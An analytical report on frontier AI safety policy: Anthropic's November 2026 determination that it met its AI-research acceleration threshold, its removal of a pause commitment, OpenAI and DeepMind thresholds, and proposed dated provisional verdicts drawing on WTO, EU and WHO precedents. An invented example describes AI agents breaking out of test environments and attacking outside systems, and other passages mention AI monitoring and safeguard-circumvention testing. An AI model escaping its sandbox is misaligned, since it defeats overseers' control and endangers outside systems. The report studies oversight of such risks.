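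METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR published a broader assessment the same day. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports its central finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. However, METR assessed well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to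 overall capabilities, and models may be improving more slowly on work that is harder to score.

The choice of baseline can also hide an acceleration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the model's ability to speed up research as "in line with current trends". That could be true of every model in a series while the trend itself doubled. Anthropic's threshold avoids this problem by comparing the present pace with the pace before AI contributed much.

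### Three statements in November

Anthropic filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator on 26 October, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and amended it on 2 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. In the October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the amendment, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI research. It also said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

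On 9 November the company released Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the system card, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again, saying it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

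Zinner argues that both November documents can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. The policy's wording supports this. A model can pass or fail the substitution test, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5.2 was not close to passing. The acceleration test has to apply to the company, because a single model doesn't have a rate of progress.

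Readers of the card could still fairly feel misled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the finding that the threshold had not been met, noting that a few days earlier METR had put the acceleration at about 1.9, and possibly as high as 3. Someone who read only the card on 9 November would have concluded that the alarm was still off. Either Anthropic reached its determination within a day, or people at the company were already close to it when the card came out. The public documents don't show which, or whether METR's findings changed anyone's mind.

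Anthropic's interests don't explain the determination very well either. The company has a reason to announce faster research, since it may attract investors. But investors can sue over a prospectus that omits an important risk, so the company also has a reason to mention a possible danger earlier than it otherwise would. That may be why the determination appeared in a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

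### Acting on an expectation

In July the acceleration test already allowed for expectation, so the determination did not require another revision. There is a good case for allowing it, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company built the models. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that much of its evidence comes from such lagging indicators. If the pace doubles on 1 January and takes six months to show up in the scores, the company will have made a year's worth of ordinary progress by 1 July, before anyone raises the alarm. A forecast could avoid most of that delay.

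But outsiders have little to check it against. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or by when. If progress in 2027 is ordinary, the company can say that it meant later models. METR could recalculate the 1.97 from data in the private August report, and others can dispute METR's reasoning. Even that kind of public argument is hard for the November determination, because Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing forecasts for future models, among other things.

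A vague forecast does less damage when it triggers an alarm than when it prevents one. If Anthropic raises an alarm because of a mistaken forecast about its future models, it will have taken some precautions early. The fourth requirement of the acceleration test allows the opposite error, because the company can decline to declare the threshold met if it doesn't expect further acceleration, even when the pace has visibly doubled. Outsiders would then need to see the forecast far more urgently, since it would be the only reason for not raising an alarm.

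### What the determination set in motion

The determination did not trigger a pause. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It promises systematic tests of its models' alignment, stronger internal attempts to defeat its safeguards, and Risk Reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outsider. Many of these measures were already on its public list of goals. In the 10 November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

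The policy promises delays in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. Companies rarely know that much about their rivals, and neither promise applies when the evidence is mixed. However, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

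It is also unclear whether any model now counts as highly capable. Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold as a company, but had said the day before that its newest released model had not. The strictest form of external review, in which reviewers see a nearly unredacted report, is compulsory only when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic could reasonably decide that it has no such model yet, in which case the strongest consequences of its early warning would not follow until a later finding that a model qualifies.

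### The pause that version 3.0 removed

The response would have been stricter a year earlier. Anthropic used to describe its policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language on 24 February 2026, less than nine months before the November determination. The company moved its more demanding precautions, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

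Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting, and many of these policies follow his general form for if-then commitments. Anthropic (2026) explained the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that governments had moved slowly and that some safeguards were beyond any single company. A RAND report, for example, described the highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

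Anthropic also said its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

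The ambiguity about whether a threshold has been reached is real, but it is a reason to define the threshold more clearly or to act early, rather than to drop the pause. Anthropic itself had applied the stricter safeguards when results were ambiguous. The argument about competitors gives much more support for dropping the pause.

The old policy already took competitors into account, though. In 2023 Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it broadened this exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund describe the change in a footnote. Anthropic's changelog for that version lists eleven notable changes but not this one, so a reader who relied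 on it would have missed that the promise had become much more conditional.

Version 3.0 therefore mainly changed what happens when nobody is sure what competitors are doing. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would often lead to the same decision if everybody knew what every developer was doing. Because that information is usually incomplete, the new rule favours continuing in cases where the old one favoured a pause.

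Critics who regard the change as a broken promise make two different accusations. Some say Anthropic abandoned a firm commitment to pause. Others say the commitment was always conditional and the company let people believe otherwise. The 2023 wording gives some support to the first accusation, and the 2024 clause gives more support to the second. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people relied on the earlier policy when making important decisions. He adds that the new policy rests on trust because the company can change it at any time.

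Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first about Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, and they still think it makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. They see three courses it could have taken: pausing and falling behind, keeping the promise and using the escape clause, or dropping the promise and explaining why. They prefer the last because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

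They also report the argument that, under the old policy, Anthropic had a motive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could force it into very expensive precautions or a pause. If that is right, a lighter response should produce more honest declarations. The November determination fits this argument, but it also fits the cynical view that a company will readily make a declaration that requires little of it. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to see what Anthropic does when a declaration would force it to take expensive precautions or pause.

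On the day of the change, readers could establish that the promised response had become weaker, that existing safeguards stayed in place, and that Anthropic had openly explained the change before reaching its higher thresholds. By the definitions used here, the change can't be a refinement, because it didn't make any threshold a better sign of danger. It comes closer to goalpost moving, because it removed the costly action that the original condition called for. Whether that was its main effect depends on two questions that later events haven't settled: whether Anthropic would otherwise have paused, and whether a pause by one company would have made anyone safer.

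Mowshowitz was sceptical of the new reports at first but now says he was wrong, because the August report disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself. In the same article he predicted that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. Anthropic has since declared the threshold crossed, which counts against the prediction that it would modify the threshold. Whether it will find another way to ignore the event is still open while it evaluates the implications.

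An earlier change to the response shows how hard timing can be to interpret. Anthropic narrowed its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in May 2025, the same month it first activated them. They no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people with unguarded access, and that few employees would be capable of theft. Readers could assess that reasoning immediately, but they could also see that the company had relaxed a requirement just as it came into force. Outsiders might never hear of any thefts that would show whether the reasoning was sound.

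### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2025 revision went further. Fortune reported at the time that the company had stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It planned to deal with that risk through its terms of use and by watching for abuse after release. When a company raises a threshold but keeps testing, critics can still compare the results with the old threshold, which they can't do if the tests end. Readers could see on the day of the revision that this evidence would be lost, and without it, it is hard to say now whether OpenAI's later models would have crossed the old threshold.

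OpenAI also changed its response, saying it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier. The two clauses interact badly because each company may treat a lapse by the other as grounds for lowering its own safeguards.

Google DeepMind has thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, for AI that accelerates AI research and for AI that automates it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as "not reached". It puts the chance that Google DeepMind will report a crossing by late 2027 at about 30%. Forecasters must predict both what the models will be able to do and whether the company will report it. A bare "not reached" is a dated claim that Google DeepMind may later have to defend, but it gives readers much less to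 examine than a figure of 1.97 would.

### What companies cannot show about themselves

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Either of them, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, judges whether redactions are serious enough to call for an outside review. The Trust can also request a review itself, but had not done so for the August report. The company also decides whether a model counts as highly capable. People inside the company may make all these decisions honestly, and at least 200 employees can read the full reports and object. But an outsider who sees only the published result can't tell whether a close decision was made honestly or to suit the company.

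A company also cannot report what it has failed to notice. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records. Before that review, it could have sincerely described the tests in a Risk Report as isolated from the internet.

Outside reviewers help with some of this, on terms that the company sets. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it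 could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, especially when the danger is that everyone moves too fast. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. It added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

METR had only limited access, but because it had read the private August report, readers learned in November that Anthropic had been less sure of its figure than the public version suggested.

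## Procedures for provisional, dated verdicts

A provisional, dated verdict is a judgement tied to the evidence available on a stated day, with a date for review and a rule for what to do in the meantime. It would keep the history of a judgement in one place. Without one, a reader has to compare a redacted report, an outside review, a system card and several versions of a prospectus to work out what Anthropic believed about its AI research threshold in August and when it changed its mind. Trade law, European policy on uncertain risks and Anthropic's archive of its safety goals each contain part of the procedure. The World Health Organization (WHO) had no such procedure in 2009, when critics accused it of changing the meaning of "pandemic", and the official verdict took two years.

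### What to write down

Whoever judges a revision would record six things on the day:

1. The old wording, the new wording and the danger the author wants to detect.
2. The evidence available, with a note of any obvious test that nobody has run.
3. A graded judgement of how probable it is that the revision is a refinement.
4. The results that would raise or lower that probability.
5. A date for review.
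6. The action that holds until then.

This form is the report's own construction, and none of the institutions discussed below uses all of it. Lakatos's rule about keeping an honest public record covers only the wording and the evidence, but someone deciding whether to connect an agent to the internet tomorrow also needs the other parts.

The verdict covers whether the revision is sound, not the author's motives. Stating confidence as a number works better than writing "probably", because two readers can agree on that word while one means 55% and the other 90%. New evidence goes into a new dated verdict, and the old one stays unchanged to keep hindsight out of it.

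### The invented example on three dates

The table shows the completed form for the safety-test exception. The author announced the exception on 10 March, predicting at most 1 break-out in 50 ordinary programming jobs. The developer runs those jobs on a sealed copy of its network so a break-out can't harm anyone.

| | 10 March: revision | 1 April: review | 12 April: after an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
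| Wording | Old: raise the alarm if an agent leaves its test environment and attacks outside systems. New: only if it does so outside a safety test. Danger: agents that ignore their limits | No change | No change |
| Evidence | 20 break-outs in 50 safety tests; nobody has tried ordinary jobs | 12 break-outs in 50 ordinary jobs | 1 break-out in 50 jobs that an outsider picked from the agent's normal work |
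| Probability of refinement | 40% | 10% | 29% |
| What would change it | Up: at most 1 break-out in 50 ordinary jobs. Down: 5 or more | Up: at most 1 break-out in 50 more typical jobs | Up: few break-outs in 50 jobs where breaking out would help |
| Next review | 1 April | 12 April | None until the author has new evidence |
| Action until then | The old condition applies, and the agent has no connection to outside systems | Same | Same |

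The reviewer also decides on 10 March that the exception will take effect only if its probability reaches 90%. That level suits someone who thinks that wrongly adopting the exception would be nine times as bad as wrongly keeping the old condition.

By 1 April the author's prediction has failed badly. If the exception is a refinement, the likeliest explanation is some fault in the jobs, so give a result like this a probability of 10%. If it isn't, give the result 60%. Then:

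> 0.4 × 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10

The author complains that the answers lay outside the network in all 50 jobs, which seldom happens in ordinary work. The reviewer grants an extension because the complaint is specific and a week of testing is enough to check it.

On 12 April the agent has broken out only once, which sounds like a vindication. But the answers lay outside in only 10 of the new jobs, and in the other 40 the agent had nothing to gain by breaking out. If it still breaks out of tempting jobs at the earlier rate of 24%, the chance of seeing at most one break-out in ten is about 27%. If the true rate is 2%, as the author's prediction implied, the chance is about 98%:

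> 0.10 × 0.98 / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.27) ≈ 0.29

The exception has regained some credibility but is still far from 90%, so the old condition stands. This verdict doesn't mean that the author moved the goalposts. The author can return with results from 50 jobs in which breaking out would help, and a good result there would be much stronger evidence.

The old wording should stay in force by default only when it gives more protection and the burden is bearable. If a town's flood mark has sunk so far into the mud that following it would mean evacuating people every week, the council should use the new mark at once and set a date to check it.

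### Temporary measures in trade law and European policy

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must normally base food-safety and plant-health measures on science, but Article 5.7 of the WTO's agreement on sanitary measures allows provisional ones. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, explains that under WTO rulings these measures must meet four requirements. A government may adopt a provisional measure only where scientific evidence is insufficient, and it must rely on the pertinent information available. To keep the measure, the government must also seek the information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk, and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

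The first serious dispute over these requirements concerned the codling moth, a pest that Japan wanted to keep out. Japan banned apples, cherries and several other products until the exporting country proposed a treatment, typically fumigation and cold storage, that protected Japan as well as the ban did. It then required further tests for each variety, even when the treatment had worked on another variety of the same fruit. The United States argued that no evidence showed variety mattered, and that a 48-year-old measure could hardly be called provisional. The WTO's appeals body ruled that a government must meet all four requirements, and that Japan had not met its duties to research and review.

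Article 5.7 therefore requires much of what a provisional verdict needs, but it does not require a fixed date or an advance statement of which results would change the measure. It also does not specify what should happen when new evidence casts doubt on a question that scientists seemed to have settled. In 2008 a WTO panel ruled that a government could return to provisional measures only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called the fundamentals of earlier knowledge into question. Lang thought this far too strict and proposed that a good reason to doubt the earlier assessment should be enough. The appeals body rejected the panel's strict test later that year. For alarm conditions, the lower threshold is also better, because reopening a verdict does little harm if it leads only to another week of tests.

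The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives guidelines for acting on a possible serious harm before scientists can fully assess it. The Commission said provisional measures should stay in force as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society. It made their provisional status depend on the progress of knowledge, not on a time limit. It also said that research must continue in the meantime, and that tight budgets and political priorities do not excuse long delays. Governments could decide case by case whether to make a producer responsible for supplying the missing evidence.

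Without a time limit, protection can't lapse just because a date has passed. But nobody has to look at the evidence on any particular day, and people who like the present arrangement can leave the data inconclusive. A review date deals with this if it only requires people to look again. In the invented example, the reviewer had to reconsider the exception on 1 April, but the date alone didn't change the agent's restrictions.

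### Anthropic's archive of dated goals

Anthropic already keeps a written history of this kind for its safety work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) lists goals with target dates, and in it the company says it will "strive to avoid" weakening them simply because it can't carry them out. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives goals the company has completed, changed or dropped. Each entry gives the full earlier wording, the date Anthropic set it, the target date, the outcome and a short explanation. Anthropic describes the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and they concern work to be done, not alarms. But the archive lets readers check a revision without relying on the company's description of it.

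For example, Anthropic promised in February to update the public version of the constitution it uses to train Claude within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it changed the start of the 90 days to the deployment of a model trained on the new text, and said it had "clarified" the language. Readers who compare the two versions can see that the deadline may now fall later, since the company can revise the text well before it deploys a model trained on it. The change may still be sensible, because a public text that no deployed model was trained on could mislead people.

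The constitution goal was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it on 19 October. The company reported that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than intended. It had also stopped routinely running a new check on training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The entry is candid, and the reason for dropping the check is good. But the explanation appeared 18 days after the target date, and Anthropic was still considering which alignment goals to set next. In the meantime, it left in place only the promise about updating the constitution.

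Anthropic also extended its deadline for the first phase of a study of extreme security practices. In April it planned to finish by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the target to 30 September, explaining that it had put the staff and money into broader security improvements that it thought would do more good. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goal, while acknowledging that it had not concentrated on physical security. The archived wording of the goal included physical security, so readers can decide whether "broadly" is fair.

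A goal with a test written into it was easier to judge, because Anthropic could not choose the standard after seeing the result. In February, Anthropic said its own method for getting past its safeguards should at least match what all the participants in its public reward scheme could find together. In October, it reported that the method had equalled or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Outsiders can't repeat the comparisons, which covered only safeguards against biological weapons, although the goal had also mentioned chemical weapons.

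| Part of the record | Article 5.7 | European Commission, 2000 | Anthropic's archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new wording | Not required | Not required | Both in full |
| Evidence on the day | The pertinent information available | A scientific evaluation, as complete as possible | A short explanation of each change |
| Graded judgement | None | The degree of uncertainty at each stage | "Moderate" or "high" confidence of meeting some goals |
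| Results that would change it | Not stated in advance | Not stated in advance | A test of success for some goals |
| Review date | A "reasonable period" | Regular reviews as knowledge develops | A fixed target date |
| Action meanwhile | The protective measure | The protective measure | None |

### The dispute over WHO's description of a pandemic

Critics usually suspect AI companies of revising a condition to avoid an alarm, but in 2009 WHO's critics suspected it of revising one to raise an alarm. Since 2003, the top of WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness had described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed those words without notice on 4 May 2009, nine days after declaring an international emergency over a new H1N1 influenza virus. On 11 June it declared a pandemic, although most patients had mild symptoms. Some commentators concluded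 that WHO had made a pandemic easier to declare in order to enrich vaccine makers, some of whose contracts with governments took effect when it declared one.

| Date | Event | Time since the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2009 | WHO changes the web page | |
| 11 June 2009 | WHO declares a pandemic | 5 weeks |
| July 2009 | Criticism appears in the media | About 2 months |
| 3 December 2009 | WHO first answers the charge of helping industry | 7 months |
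| 10 August 2010 | WHO declares the pandemic over and names its emergency advisers | 15 months |
| 7 March 2011 | A review committee issues draft findings | 22 months |
| 5 May 2011 | The World Health Assembly's version of the final report | 24 months |

WHO's draft *Report of the Review Committee* (2011) was a provisional verdict, since governments and others could comment on it before the committee met again on 28 March. The official final version is WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). If that version marks the end of the process, the verdict lag was two years and a day.

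WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) is the published edition of the committee's report. The committee found no evidence of malfeasance and no sign that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It also found that WHO had waited to make the declaration until the virus was undeniably spreading through communities in several regions. But it blamed WHO for the unannounced edit, which had "invited suspicion" of a secret change of definition.

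The deleted words had not determined when WHO raised the alarm. WHO declared a pandemic when a virus reached phase 6 of WHO's alert scale, which required sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region and one country in another. Severity was not a criterion. *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza*, from the European Union's disease-control agency (ECDC), notes how easily people confused a description with a definition.

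The argument continued after the committee's report. In *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza* (July 2011), Doshi agreed that the deleted phrase was unrelated to the criteria WHO applied, but argued that WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza and that the criteria for its phases had changed too. H1N1 would not have counted as a pandemic virus under the 2005 guidelines, which required a new subtype, but the 2009 guidelines accepted a new mixture of genes from existing viruses.

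That change mattered more than the edit, and its timing counts in WHO's favor. Work on the new guidelines began in November 2007, and WHO put a draft on its website for public comment in October and November 2008. Nobody detected the virus until months later, so WHO could not have tailored the draft's conditions to the outbreak. The final text appeared in April 2009, just as the outbreak began, so a suspicious reader would want to compare it with the draft.

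If WHO had published a dated note on 4 May with the old and new wording, its reason for the change and a statement that the phase criteria remained the same, people could have assessed the edit then instead of two years later. The reason is still in dispute. According to the committee, a web manager carrying out a regular review noticed that the page confused pandemics in general with a feared pandemic of H5N1 bird flu. Doshi attributes the edit to a question from a CNN reporter. Both accounts may be true, but a dated note would have settled the question. The committee reported that WHO had tracked and dated changes to its web pages since that May, and recommended a clear archive of them.

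The severity of the virus was much harder to judge early. In a study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August 2009, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, which turned out to be about five times too high. The committee insisted that reasonable criticism must rest on what people knew at the time, and noted that severity remained very uncertain well after governments had to order vaccine. A dated record could have shortened the dispute about WHO's wording, but governments would still have had to decide about vaccine without knowing how many people would die.

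### Missed reviews and endless extensions

Under the WTO rulings, a government that misses its review loses the right to keep the protective measure. This gives governments a strong reason to do the research, but Lang objects that the public may lose its protection even though the grounds for it are just as strong. He also finds the rule illogical, because a government that loses the benefit of Article 5.7 must carry out a full risk assessment, yet the measure was provisional because there was too little evidence for one.

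Lang proposes that the measure should stay in force while the WTO requires the government to carry out the missing research and review. The United States had argued against a similar reading in the Japanese case, warning that it would let governments keep provisional measures indefinitely. Lang answers that governments would still have to show that the evidence was insufficient, and that the WTO could supervise the research more closely. The WTO has used the rule that protection lapses, while Lang's alternative was only a proposal when he published it. The Commission's guidelines also keep protection in place while the evidence is inconclusive, though they don't deal separately with a government that fails to review.

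Lang's rule has an advantage for alarm conditions that it lacks in trade. Japan both benefited from the restriction and controlled the research, so it had a reason to delay. In the invented example, the developer controls the tests but wants the restriction lifted, so it has a reason to avoid delay if the old condition stays in force until the review. The American objection would apply again if a regulator imposed the restriction and was also the only body able to run the tests. In that case, the developer should have the right to pay for an independent test.

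Extensions need a limit as well. One possible rule, constructed here and untried as far as the sources show, would let each extension last at most half as long as the period before it. The author in the example had 22 days until the first review, so the first extension could last 11 days and the second 5. However many extensions the author requested, the whole wait would stay under 44 days. Five days is too short for another 50 jobs, so the record closes on 12 April. Anthropic's security study had an initial period of 43 days and then an extension of 138, more than three times as long. That may have been reasonable for a research project, but it would be a long time to suspend an alarm.

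Feyerabend's objection to time limits has less force here because this limit ends only the wait. The author can keep working on the exception and propose it again, but resubmitting it doesn't erase the break-outs already on the record.

None of this can stop a company from abandoning a voluntary procedure, though a public record makes it easier for other people to notice.

### Reviewers whom the reviser chooses

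Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. The company grades its own goals, and it appoints the outside experts who review its Risk Reports.

WHO's committee shows what an appointed reviewer can achieve. WHO's Director-General proposed the review and WHO staff helped to supply the evidence, but the committee heard testimony in sessions open to the media, had unrestricted access to internal documents and published its members' interests. It criticised WHO at length for being secretive about its advisers and handling their possible conflicts of interest poorly. It also cleared WHO of the most serious charge, though an outsider can't be sure that a committee with no ties to WHO would have done the same.

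The WTO goes further, because another government can bring a complaint and a panel then decides it. Japan could not choose whether anyone would examine its varietal tests. AI has no equivalent process. Anthropic has set itself a 15 December 2026 deadline for a policy proposal on embedded third-party evaluators. This could bring reviewers closer to the evidence, but who chooses and pays them matters as much as how close they get.

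Setting the rule for action in advance can reduce the damage a friendly reviewer does. Suppose the author of the safety-test exception picks a reviewer who starts at 80% instead of 40% but accepts the other figures. That reviewer's estimate falls to 40% on 1 April and rises to 71% on 12 April, so the old condition still stands. A reviewer who starts at 95% ends at 92%, and the exception takes effect. But the starting figure is on record from 10 March, so critics can ask what justified such confidence before anyone had tested an ordinary job.

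### False alarms and lost trust

Keeping the protective wording in force during every dispute will produce false alarms, and people may stop listening. WHO's experience gives some support to this worry. By the time there was enough vaccine, public interest had waned in some countries. Some governments had unused stocks, partly for that reason and partly because most people turned out to need only one dose. By early 2010, critics were calling the pandemic "fake".

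WHO tried to tell people from the start how uncertain its alarm was, but this did not prevent the accusations. On the day of the declaration, its Director-General said that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity, at least at first, and that the overwhelming majority of patients were recovering fully. However, WHO also kept its advisers' names secret, stopped its regular press conferences on the pandemic after the declaration, and took almost five months to answer the charge about industry. We can't tell from this case how much trust it lost through the alarm itself and how much through its conduct.

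The committee wanted WHO to measure severity separately from spread, to define words such as "mild" and "severe" in numbers, and to state how uncertain its estimates were. An AI developer could likewise report the frequency of its agents' break-outs separately from the harm the agents could do. Readers would then be less likely to take a high break-out figure as a prediction of disaster.

Less restrictive measures also help. The Commission asked for measures proportionate to the level of protection a society has chosen, and noted that a total ban may be excessive. In the invented example, the developer disconnects one agent from outside systems and continues its other work. If the exception proves sound, the false alarm will have restricted the agent's use for a few weeks. People may also accept the end of an alarm more readily when it comes at a review announced in advance than when the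 alarm's author drops it under pressure. WHO's case doesn't test this, because WHO had set no date for reviewing its declaration.
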